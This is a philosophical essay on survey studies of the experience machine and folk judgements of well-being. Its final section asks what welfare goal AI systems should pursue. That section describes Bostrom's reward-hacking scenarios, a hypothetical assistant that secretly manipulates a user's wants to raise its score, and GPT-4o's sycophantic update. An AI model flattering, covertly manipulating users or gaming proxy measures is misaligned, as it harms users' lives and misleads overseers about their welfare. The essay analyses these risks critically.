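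Many of the reasons people gave for refusing to plug into Nozick's experience machine had little to do with well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 per cent of those who refused had ignored one of the stipulations, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Some said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had stipulated that everyone else could plug in too. Another 9 per cent disliked the idea of coming out every two years to choose new experiences, as the 1974 version requires.

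Philosophers seem no better at imagining the case correctly. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr that the entry describes, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had imagined the case wrongly in some such way, compared with 39 per cent of other people. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than other people when they answered several versions of the case.

People who refuse a child's mind may likewise still be picturing the mistreatment that we have ruled out.

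### People who are already in the machine

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in 2010. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his version, a man comes to your door, tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks if you would like him to unplug you.

De Brigard gave different versions to groups of about 24 students. When real life outside the machine was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent did. When he said only that life outside would be nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

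De Brigard concluded that people dislike leaving the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still defends this explanation and adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

The result is weaker than it first appears. The encyclopedia entry's figure of 13 per cent choosing reality in the reversed scenario comes from the prison version, in which staying in the machine would be better on almost any theory of well-being. The Monaco version is more revealing, but it had only 24 participants, so the share choosing reality in a larger population could easily be 30 or 70 per cent. Status quo bias also remains in the reversed scenario, where it favours the machine. Even someone without that bias might reasonably mind losing the only friends they had ever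 known.

### How much of the refusal is status quo bias

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. He asked students to advise Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine without knowing it. Nearly all of Boris's most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. Whether he chooses the machine or reality, he will forget the choice and believe he is in reality. About 55 per cent said the machine would be best for him, compared with the 16 per cent who had accepted Nozick's original offer.

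Weijers's workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), divide this increase of about 40 percentage points into three steps. Rewriting the scenario to remove distractions added 16 points, asking about a stranger instead of oneself added 12, and giving the stranger no single status quo added another 12. An earlier run of the last comparison also found a 12-point difference, as 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for Boris when he had lived both lives and 48 per cent of 93 chose it when he hadn't.

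Status quo bias therefore accounts for 12 of the 84 percentage points of refusal, or one refusal in seven. If attachment to their own lives also explains why some people refuse for themselves but not for strangers, the figure rises to 24 points, or just over a quarter of refusals. On Weijers's own figures, then, status quo bias explains well under half of the refusals, although he had earlier called it the best explanation of them in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*. These shares might differ if he had made his changes in another order.

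About 45 per cent of the students still chose reality for Boris, although it would give him much less pleasure. Those who chose the machine need not be hedonists, since they may think reality matters but so much extra pleasure matters more. Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally enjoyable and asked 81 people which was better for Boris. Seventy-three chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine life would be safer or more pleasant.

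The encyclopedia entry criticises this study severely because it did not let participants answer that the lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. Cosker-Rowland had anticipated the objection. People who saw no difference should have split about evenly, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most explained their answer by saying that reality matters in itself.

The entry has a better objection, which it calls the freebie problem. If people lose no pleasure by choosing reality, anyone who thinks reality might matter has a reason to choose it, even if they are nearly sure that hedonism is true. The experiment therefore shows that few people are certain that reality has no value, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. Aristotle's argument works only if people would give up some pleasure, because the childlike life has to be the more pleasant one.

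### Friends, pills and pure pleasure

In the scenarios in his 2018 slides, Weijers told people to suppose that the machine works perfectly and to ignore the effects on others. Of 140 American online workers, 42 per cent said that they should accept a place in it. He then told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into their own machines. The participants would never see them again, but the machine would provide convincing imitations. This time 68 per cent accepted. Much of what people value in reality seems to be the company of particular people, which a contented patient with a devoted sister still has.

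The slides also bear on the idea that we value reality because it has usually brought us pleasure. People who had felt depressed for more of the past week were more likely to accept the first offer. Perhaps they had learned to expect less pleasure from reality, but they also had more to gain from the machine, so a non-hedonist could predict the same result. Weijers admits he was "fishing" among many possible factors without correcting for their number. Depression also made no clear difference in the second survey.

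Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, compared the machine with a less disruptive pill. According to the encyclopedia entry, 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent the pill. The entry objects to this comparison because the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive. That makes the pill a poor test of whether reality matters, but closer to the case of Foot's patient, who sees real leaves and is far happier about them than most of us would be. The result suggests that about half of people don't insist that their feelings suit their circumstances. But someone who takes the pill can still follow an argument and plan next year, so the result is little evidence of whether people would accept losing those abilities.

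The entry describes another scenario without illusion. Kelly Inglis surveyed people at a Chinese university about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives constant pleasure but no imitation world. Only 5.3 per cent called this a good future that we should try to bring about. However, they were judging the future of all sentient life, not what would be good for one person. Some may also have found the prospect boring or disgusting and ignored the stipulated pleasure.

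### Whether the same biases affect the child and the patient

Status quo bias is less of a problem for Aristotle's argument than for Nozick's. A father considering his newborn daughter's future isn't comparing her present life with a new one, because she has hardly begun to live. The bias is more likely to affect the father in Foot's example, whose child is healthy and would lose abilities she already has.

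We can reverse Foot's example as De Brigard reversed Nozick's. Suppose a woman of twenty has never developed mentally beyond the age of four and is delighted with her life. A safe drug would let her mind develop, but she would then enjoy life slightly less. If attachment to the present state explains why we would refuse the operation, we should also refuse the drug. Many parents would probably want her to have it, though they might well hesitate if she would stop loving the people and games she loves now. Hesitating for that reason would show how much the relationships matter, but it would not show that understanding is worthless.

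Poor imagination is harder to deal with. Smith, in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine*, argues that some thought experiments can't be tested by survey, because people need certain feelings to understand them and don't have those feelings while filling in a form. Reading that a man is happy all day picking up leaves doesn't make anyone feel as he does. According to the encyclopedia entry, that detachment can be an advantage, since strong feelings bias our choices. This may be true when we are frightened of a tank and electrodes. But if pleasure makes the patient's life good, someone who feels none of it may easily underrate it.

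### What people mean by happiness and well-being

Other researchers describe a life and ask how happy the person is, or how well the life is going. Phillips, Gruber, Knobe and colleagues tested whether moral character affects the answers. They recruited 294 members of the public and 299 academics, including 34 experts on happiness, and described a person who met the usual scientific definition of happiness. Even the experts' answers depended partly on whether that person was morally good.

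Kneer and Haybron suggest instead, in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, that people take extreme wickedness as a sign that something is psychologically wrong, and so doubt that the person feels as good as the story says. In later experiments, reported in *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* (2023), they described people who wronged outsiders with their society's approval. For most participants, bad character made it much less likely that the person had a good life but made no difference to whether the person was happy. This weakens Foot's suggestion that our idea of happiness excludes the pursuit of evil, at least as a claim about how people ordinarily use the word.

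In the cases of the child and the patient, intelligence matters more than morality. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Yang, Knobe and Dunham in which ratings of happiness didn't vary with intelligence. If that holds generally, people would call the leaf-picker happy without hesitation. They might still think he was badly off, so researchers also need to ask about well-being.

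In *Happiness and well-being*, Kneer and Haybron (2024) asked participants to rate a cheerful man before and after they learned that his family and friends secretly despise him. As Bronsteen and colleagues report, his state of mind mattered most for every term participants rated, but the deception lowered ratings of whether he was "doing well" more than ratings of whether he was "happy". In further experiments that varied feelings and circumstances separately, good feelings again had the larger effect, but circumstances still had a sizeable one.

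### Whether happiness matters most

Bronsteen and colleagues tested hedonism against two rival theories. In their first experiment, each of 1,253 people read one of 27 short biographies of Richard, a painter, investor or footballer. The biographies differed in his happiness, his achievements or whether he had wanted that career. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how well his life went for him.

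| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

In the second experiment, 1,128 people judged lives in which happiness conflicted with something else. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, goes bowling with friends and enjoys herself, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she has become one but is miserable. Across the different careers, people who were happy without getting what they wanted received an average rating of 5.57, while those who got what they wanted but were unhappy received 3.71. When happiness conflicted with success, the average was 5.02 for people who were happy but unsuccessful and 3.89 for those who were successful but unhappy.

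Bronsteen and colleagues conclude that ordinary people count all three goods but give happiness the most weight. But in the table, much of this weight comes from how bad it is to be unhappy. Making Richard sad instead of neutral lowered his score by 1.91 points, while making him happy instead of neutral raised it by only 0.91, about as much as great achievement (0.77) or getting what he wanted (0.99). The child and the patient are both contented, so the upper half of the scale is more relevant to them, and happiness had no special importance in that half.

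Besides being happy, Jenny has friends, teaches a skill and knows what she is missing. A high rating for her life shows that people don't think fame is necessary for doing well, and Aristotle and Foot would agree that it isn't.

Philosophers answer such questions differently, or at least hold different theories. Bronsteen and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 13 per cent of philosophers accepted hedonism and 53 per cent an objective-list view, while 77 per cent said they would stay out of the experience machine. Philosophers may have thought harder about the question or learned the standard answer as students.

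### A contented chimpanzee

None of these experiments tested judgements about a child's mind or a lobotomy, and the closest is about an animal. Robbins, Franks and von Keyserlingk (2018), in *'More than a feeling'*, recruited 502 Americans online to judge a chimpanzee called Sally. In one version she lives alone in a research facility in poor health, and a daily drug makes her feel excellent almost all the time. In another she lives in the jungle with her troop and offspring, is healthy and feels terrible almost all the time.

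On a scale from 1 to 7, the drugged Sally scored 2.94 for welfare and the miserable Sally scored 4.02. The gap was smaller for "well-being" (3.24 against 3.70) and larger for whether her life was worth living (3.46 against 5.32). Yet people agreed much more readily that the drugged Sally was happy. They seem to have accepted that she felt good but still thought she was doing badly.

This fits Foot's view of the patient, but the drugged Sally is also sick and alone, while the leaf-picker may be healthy and greatly loved. People may have been responding to her illness rather than the emptiness of her days. They may also expect something different from a chimpanzee's life than from a human one. In the studies of Richard and Jenny, feelings mattered more than fame, but health and companionship carry much more weight than fame.

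Short invented stories can test only the goods that researchers put into them. Saito, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating others' well-being*, instead used about 1,200 fictional biographies of celebrities. Each of 6,000 Japanese adults read six and rated whether the person had a good, happy and meaningful life. Success, public recognition and artistic work generally raised the ratings, and personal hardship lowered them, especially for happiness. Ratings for a good life and a happy life correlated at 0.83. This correlation may be partly because everyone answered the questions in the same order on the same scale. It may also be that happiness and success usually seem to go together when we read about real people, which would give us little practice in judging them separately.

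### What such results can settle

The experiments weaken appeals to what everyone would choose. Across these versions of the machine and the pill, between 10 and 87 per cent of people chose the more artificial option, depending on what the researchers offered and how they described it. A philosopher who says that nobody would keep a child's mind for life is making a prediction that could be wrong. If one person in five accepted the offer after properly understanding it, a defender of Aristotle's premise would need a reason for calling those people less sensible than the rest.

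Discrediting a person's refusal doesn't show that they should have accepted. If a woman turns down the childlike life only because she dislikes change, her answer isn't evidence of which life is better for her. Bias can also favour hedonism, as it did when De Brigard's students were asked to imagine that they were already in the machine. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, reports that hedonists have used the conflicting results to argue that there is no widespread intuition against their theory. That would remove one objection to hedonism without giving us a reason to accept it.

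Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that even a unanimous choice couldn't decide between theories of well-being. On Baber's view, only someone who already thinks getting what we want is good for us should treat our choices as relevant. This goes too far, because a choice can be evidence of what is good for someone without making it good. We ask experienced climbers which route is safer, although their preference doesn't make it safe. But climbers have seen people fall, and we have no similar way to check whether someone is right about well-being. The studies that ask what is best for Boris, or how well Jenny's life is going, rely less on choice.

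A person's own judgements can also conflict. In Weijers's experience, people without philosophical training confidently say whether something they never experience can make their lives go worse. But they often contradict that answer when asked whether an insult behind their back harms them if they never feel its effects, and a survey can't settle which answer they should give up.

To test Aristotle's argument directly, researchers would need to ask people to choose between a childlike life and an adult life for a newborn, stipulate that the childlike life is more pleasant, and let them answer that the two are equally good. They would also need to check that people had accepted the stipulations, and to ask others about the woman who could take the drug. If nearly everyone still preferred the adult life, status quo bias and careless reading would be poor explanations. But this result wouldn't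 show whether Fanciullo or his critics are right, because both sides would predict it.

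## Human welfare as a goal for AI systems

Suppose a government measures well-being by asking people how cheerful they feel. Even if hedonism is false, the survey will probably do little harm, because cheerful people usually have friends, decent health and something to do. The same mistake is more dangerous in an AI system that searches for whatever raises the score. Cheerfulness and friendship now tend to go together, but the system may find a way to make someone cheerful that leaves her with no friends. It could then produce large numbers of people like Foot's contented patients, who were rare casualties of an operation.

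### Thought experiments about AI and happiness

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, describes a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock. Stock predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be so much more fun that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that this was possible and said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that we tend to do what makes us happy, but denies that happiness is our only reason for doing it. He also says he wouldn't value a screensaver that made beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He thinks full value requires both a real discovery and a person who takes joy in it. This is close to the hybrid view, though "full" allows that the joy may have some value by itself.

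A commenter on the essay doubted that the pill could work, because the person taking it would look for the accomplishment and find none. Foot's remarks about pride support this. A woman who knows she has discovered nothing may be elated, but she can't take joy in a discovery. To give her that joy, the pill would also have to deceive her, as Nozick's machine does.

Yudkowsky also cares whether people become happy through their own efforts, even if they would never find out that something else had arranged their happiness. He thinks this matters especially when an agent is powerful enough to alter people's futures without their knowledge. But he is describing the future he wants, which includes more than well-being. A hedonist can agree that such manipulation is wrong and still deny that it makes anyone worse off.

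In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and so needs a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making money, and it gets better at these as it becomes more capable. Eventually it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. Its earlier good behaviour gave no warning, because a system with a better goal would have behaved in much the same way while it was weak.

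Programmers can't easily fix this by forbidding particular methods, because each ban leaves the mistaken goal in place. An article from IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, discusses Bostrom's related example of an AI with the goal of making us smile. The AI could paralyse our faces. If the programmers forbade it to interfere directly with our facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them.

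The sponsor is a more extreme version of Foot's contented patient. If pleasure minus pain averages 5 across eight billion people, electrodes that held it at 10 would double human well-being by Bentham's formula. But the story combines two objections. Bostrom says the sponsor might not have wanted to become "a grinning idiot", so one objection is that nobody asked. The other is that the procedure would be bad for the sponsor even if the sponsor understood and requested it. Anyone who accepts this second objection agrees with Foot, while a hedonist can reply, as before, that our alarm is only a learned reaction. The story therefore doesn't refute hedonism, but it makes hedonism's implications much harder to ignore.

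In an AI version of Aristotle's example, a system looks after a newborn girl and aims only to maximise her pleasure. Suppose, as before, that pleasure minus pain averages 6 a year with a child's mind and 5 with an adult's. If she grows up at 12 and lives to 80, her total is 12 × 6 + 68 × 5 = 412. If the system stops her mind from developing, her total is 80 × 6 = 480. The system would therefore stop her development, which few fathers would choose for her sake.

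In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what would be left to value if AI did all the useful work and people could alter their own minds at will. He offers five "rings of defence" against futility, and pleasure is only one of them. The Independent gives examples of others. People could enhance their minds and come to appreciate natural beauty or quantum physics in new ways. They could adopt an "artificial purpose", as people do when they set out to climb Everest. They could also care for someone they love, or make a present by hand to express a particular feeling.

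Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the book points out that a feeling of deep meaning would be just as easy to produce as a feeling of pleasure. Replacing "How happy are you?" with "How meaningful does your life feel?" would therefore do little to stop an AI system from using electrodes to raise the score. Depth of object is harder to fake, because a mother who wants a present that her son made himself can't get it from a machine, however she feels. Artificial purposes are a weaker defence, because Aristotle, who valued play only as rest, would probably regard pursuing them as playing games.

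### Three policies for one user

A less extreme system can also make the wrong choice. Nadia has moved to a new city for work. She phones her old friends, practises the cello and talks to an AI assistant most evenings. Suppose the assistant can follow one of three policies for the next year:

- **Flatter her.** It agrees with everything she says and is always more fun than practising or phoning anyone.
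- **Lower her wants.** It gradually persuades her that close friends and ambitions are more trouble than they are worth.
- **Help her.** It encourages her to join an orchestra and tells her when she has been unfair to a friend, which she doesn't always enjoy.

These invented figures are scores out of 10 for her condition at the end of the year. The last column is the average of mood, friendships and skills.

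| Policy | Mood | Life satisfaction | Friendships kept | Skills kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter her | 8 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Lower her wants | 7 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Help her | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

A system that maximises mood will flatter her, one that maximises life satisfaction will lead her to want less, and one that maximises the average will help her. The average depends on the weight given to each part. If friendships and skills have equal weight, flattery scores highest once mood has more than two thirds of the total weight. A developer who chooses the weights therefore takes a position in the dispute between hedonists and their critics, perhaps without noticing.

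Contentment is especially easy to raise by changing what someone wants. Suppose an AI assistant is scored on the share of Nadia's wants that are met, and she has six of the ten things she wants. Helping her get two more raises the share from 60 to 80 per cent. Persuading her to stop wanting the other four, or to want only the warm flat she already has, raises it to 100 per cent. Epicurus also recommended wanting less, but his followers could think about his advice and reject it. Nadia doesn't know that the assistant is trying to change her mind, or that it is doing so because this is the easiest way to raise its score.

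We could instead measure her welfare against the ten things she wanted at the start. Talking her out of four of them would then leave her at 60 per cent. But if she joins the orchestra, loves it and no longer wants the promotion, the missing promotion still lowers her score. A designer would have to decide which of her earlier values still count, as in the cases of dementia.

### Training on approval

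Companies already train AI models partly on whether people like their answers. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this. A model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. OpenAI then adjusts the model so that highly rated answers become more likely.

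In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after it finished releasing it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

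OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Clicks may not have been the only cause, since OpenAI thinks several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The episode doesn't favour Foot over the hedonists, because a click measures approval of an answer, not how pleasant someone's life is. Hedonists would object to sycophantic conversations too, since OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that they can be unsettling and distressing. But the episode shows how a company can treat people's liking for something as evidence that it is good for them, and give too little weight to the few people who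 notice a problem.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as exploiting the quirks of the people who rate answers instead of improving the answers. Integrity Institute's *Claude’s AI Constitution Series* reports a 2026 study in *Science* in which people found sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to the AI for similar questions. If so, a company that checked its approval ratings against users' trust and return visits would find that all three agreed, but flattery could be raising all of them.

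One of OpenAI's first remedies was to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with flattery that people soon tire of. It helps less in Nadia's case, because she will be most satisfied after a year if the assistant has persuaded her to want little.

### What developers say about users' long-term good

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say that Claude should give weight to a user's "long-term flourishing" and not just to immediate interests. They want people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion. They consider relying on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for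 emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other support.

Asking what a person would endorse on reflection fits an own-values view. But Askell and colleagues also say that we generally recognise honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth as signs of real care, which is closer to an objective list. The two views usually lead to the same advice, but they conflict if a man decides, after careful thought, that he wants no company but Claude's. Askell and colleagues warn against both fostering isolation and paternalism, and leave such cases largely to Claude's judgement.

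OpenAI is more reluctant to have its models decide what is good for people. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, says that a model may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's best interests, but should respect the user's final decision. In one example, a user who is short of money and needs only quick coding hints asks about a paid plan, and the model should say that the free one may be enough.

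OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company aims to benefit humanity but doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If models chose which instructions to follow according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be making moral decisions for a very large number of people. Yet the document also says that OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", which requires some idea of which time is beneficial. If Nadia spends three hours an evening with the assistant and says she loves it, OpenAI can't tell from that alone whether the time is doing her good.

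Jason Wolfe of OpenAI announced a new section of the company's Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", as quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*. It aims to keep people connected to the wider world and to avoid patterns that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section is at "root" level, so neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says the company will also test future models for emotional reliance before releasing them. A company can protect friendships without deciding whether they are good in themselves or only because they make people happy.

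These documents set out what companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which was sycophantic even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

### Measuring flourishing

A developer could test whether a model's answers support a good life as a whole by scoring them separately in areas such as health, money, close relationships and faith. The developer would then have to decide how to combine the scores.

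One option is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, so it behaves like a multiplying rule for depth. Scores of 10, 10 and 1 in three areas have an ordinary average of 7 but a geometric mean of about 4.6, so a model couldn't make up for terrible advice about relationships with excellent advice about money. But the rule makes the choice of areas very important. Someone who thinks faith has no place in a good life would object if a model lost many points for being weak on it.

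Such a score would measure the quality of answers, not how people's lives go afterwards. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* describes a test with the same limitation, in which newer models take over conversations that older Claude models sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 4.1. This is a large improvement in the model's responses, but someone would have to follow up with users to find out whether it helped them.

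Following up with people over time matters most when they use a chatbot for company. Each conversation might make a lonely man feel better, while a month of them leaves him with fewer reasons to go out. Asking him how he feels after each one wouldn't reveal this. Comparing heavy users with light ones wouldn't show whether heavy use causes loneliness, because the loneliest people may talk to chatbots most. Even evidence that it does wouldn't separate the theories, because loneliness hurts, so a hedonist can count it as harm too. Researchers would need to find people who have lost their friends because of a chatbot and feel very good about it.

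### Objections to building depth into the goal

If a developer accepted Foot's argument and told its model to steer users towards deeper lives, the model would steer a man who wants to spend Sunday watching cartoons towards discussing Tolstoy instead. This is paternalistic and may not benefit him. The model would also keep encouraging Heathwood's character Ira, who was happier after he let his friendships lapse, to revive them. A father who gives his daughter the cure for the virus knows and loves her, and she can't yet choose for herself, whereas an AI company is choosing for hundreds of millions of adults it has never met.

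People also disagree about what is deep. A nun, a trader and a man who has left a violent family would rank the items on Foot's list of home, family, work and friendship very differently. The people who write an AI company's principles are likely to be educated, ambitious and fond of books. If they build in their own idea of depth, a system that talks to everyone could spread the elitism about simple lives that depth theorists already find hard to avoid. It might also push everyone towards the same few activities, which would be a loss even if those activities were deep.

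An assistant can manipulate depth scores in the same way as mood scores. If it tries to preserve Nadia's friendships by counting the messages she sends, it can raise the count by prompting her to send more birthday greetings. If it measures skills by hours of practice, she may end up playing scales she hates. It could raise her score on a questionnaire about meaning through the manipulation in *Deep Utopia*, where people feel that everything is profound. More detailed measures would be harder to cheat, but the system would have to watch more of her private life.

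The risk of paternalism doesn't justify going back to mood or approval as the goal, because a system that flatters Nadia until she stops phoning her friends also changes her life in a way she never chose. A developer also can't avoid the problem by leaving welfare out, because any rule for choosing between answers will help some users more than others. Even an assistant that only follows instructions has to decide whether to mention that a request looks like a mistake.

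### Considered preferences, several measures and limits

A developer could have the system follow what people would want after careful thought. This respects Ira's wish to be alone, and it prevents the system from flattering Nadia if she would be horrified to learn the flattery's effects. It works less well if the system can influence that thought. After a year of being told that friends are a nuisance, Nadia might calmly endorse her new life. The developer could instead ask whether she would have agreed to the policy beforehand, knowing how it would change what she wants. That would rule out most secret persuasion while still letting her ask for help to become less ambitious.

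Considered preferences give little guidance for young children, because, as Skelton argues, what children want doesn't cover everything that is good for them. A system that looks after a six-year-old needs an account of what is good for her that includes more than what she now enjoys. It might add learning, friendship and a growing ability to make her own decisions. Paternalism is also a much weaker objection here, because adults already make many choices for her.

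Another approach is to keep several measures separate rather than combine them into a single score. If Nadia's mood has improved while her friendships have declined, someone can look into what happened. This is useful only if the measures go wrong in different ways. Flattery could raise approval, trust and repeated use, but an occasional conversation with Nadia's sister might reveal what those measures missed. However, an assistant has to give one answer at a time, so its designer still needs a rule for what the assistant should do when the measures conflict.

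Depth could also serve as a limit instead of a target. The system would try to do what Nadia asks, or to cheer her up, but could not use methods that damage her friendships, skills or judgement. Suppose she would have ended the year with 7 for friendships and 6 for skills without the assistant. If the system may choose only policies that leave her at least that well off in both, it can't flatter her or lower her wants. Under a fourth policy, it jokes more and criticises less, and she ends the year with 7 for mood, 7 for friendships and 6 for skills. A system that maximises the average would still choose to help her, because that policy averages 7 and the fourth averages 6.7. A system that maximises mood within the limit would choose the fourth policy and stop pressing her about the orchestra.

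OpenAI took a somewhat similar approach after the GPT-4o update, when it promised to block a release over concerns about a model's behaviour, even if it can't measure the problem precisely and user tests look good. The testers who felt that something was off didn't need a theory of what makes a conversation good. Similarly, we can see that Nadia has lost her friends because of flattery without knowing how many points of pleasure a friendship is worth.

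A hedonist has some reason to accept such a limit too. Anyone who doubts hedonism even slightly should worry that people with electrodes in their pleasure centres would never want them removed, so a mistake could be permanent. If hedonism turned out to be true, we could still add the pleasure later. The hedonist can reply that while we wait, people who could have been ecstatic would live and die with ordinary pleasures. This reply is stronger for people in severe pain than for people like Nadia, and a limit could make exceptions for relieving pain.

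A limit would still need exceptions for adults who knowingly give things up. If Nadia decides to sell her cello and stop playing, the assistant shouldn't obstruct her to keep her skills score from falling. A system that pushes hard to improve her mood may also leave her friendships at the minimum, where any error in measuring them could mean they are actually below it.

More seriously, a limit on causing damage only protects what people already have, so it does little for those who have very little. It forbids a system from giving a healthy girl the virus that would leave her contented and simple, but it doesn't require the system to offer her the cure if she catches the virus some other way, or to help a man who has been lonely all his life make his first friend. A goal that required such help would have to include some of the goods that the hedonist's formula leaves out.
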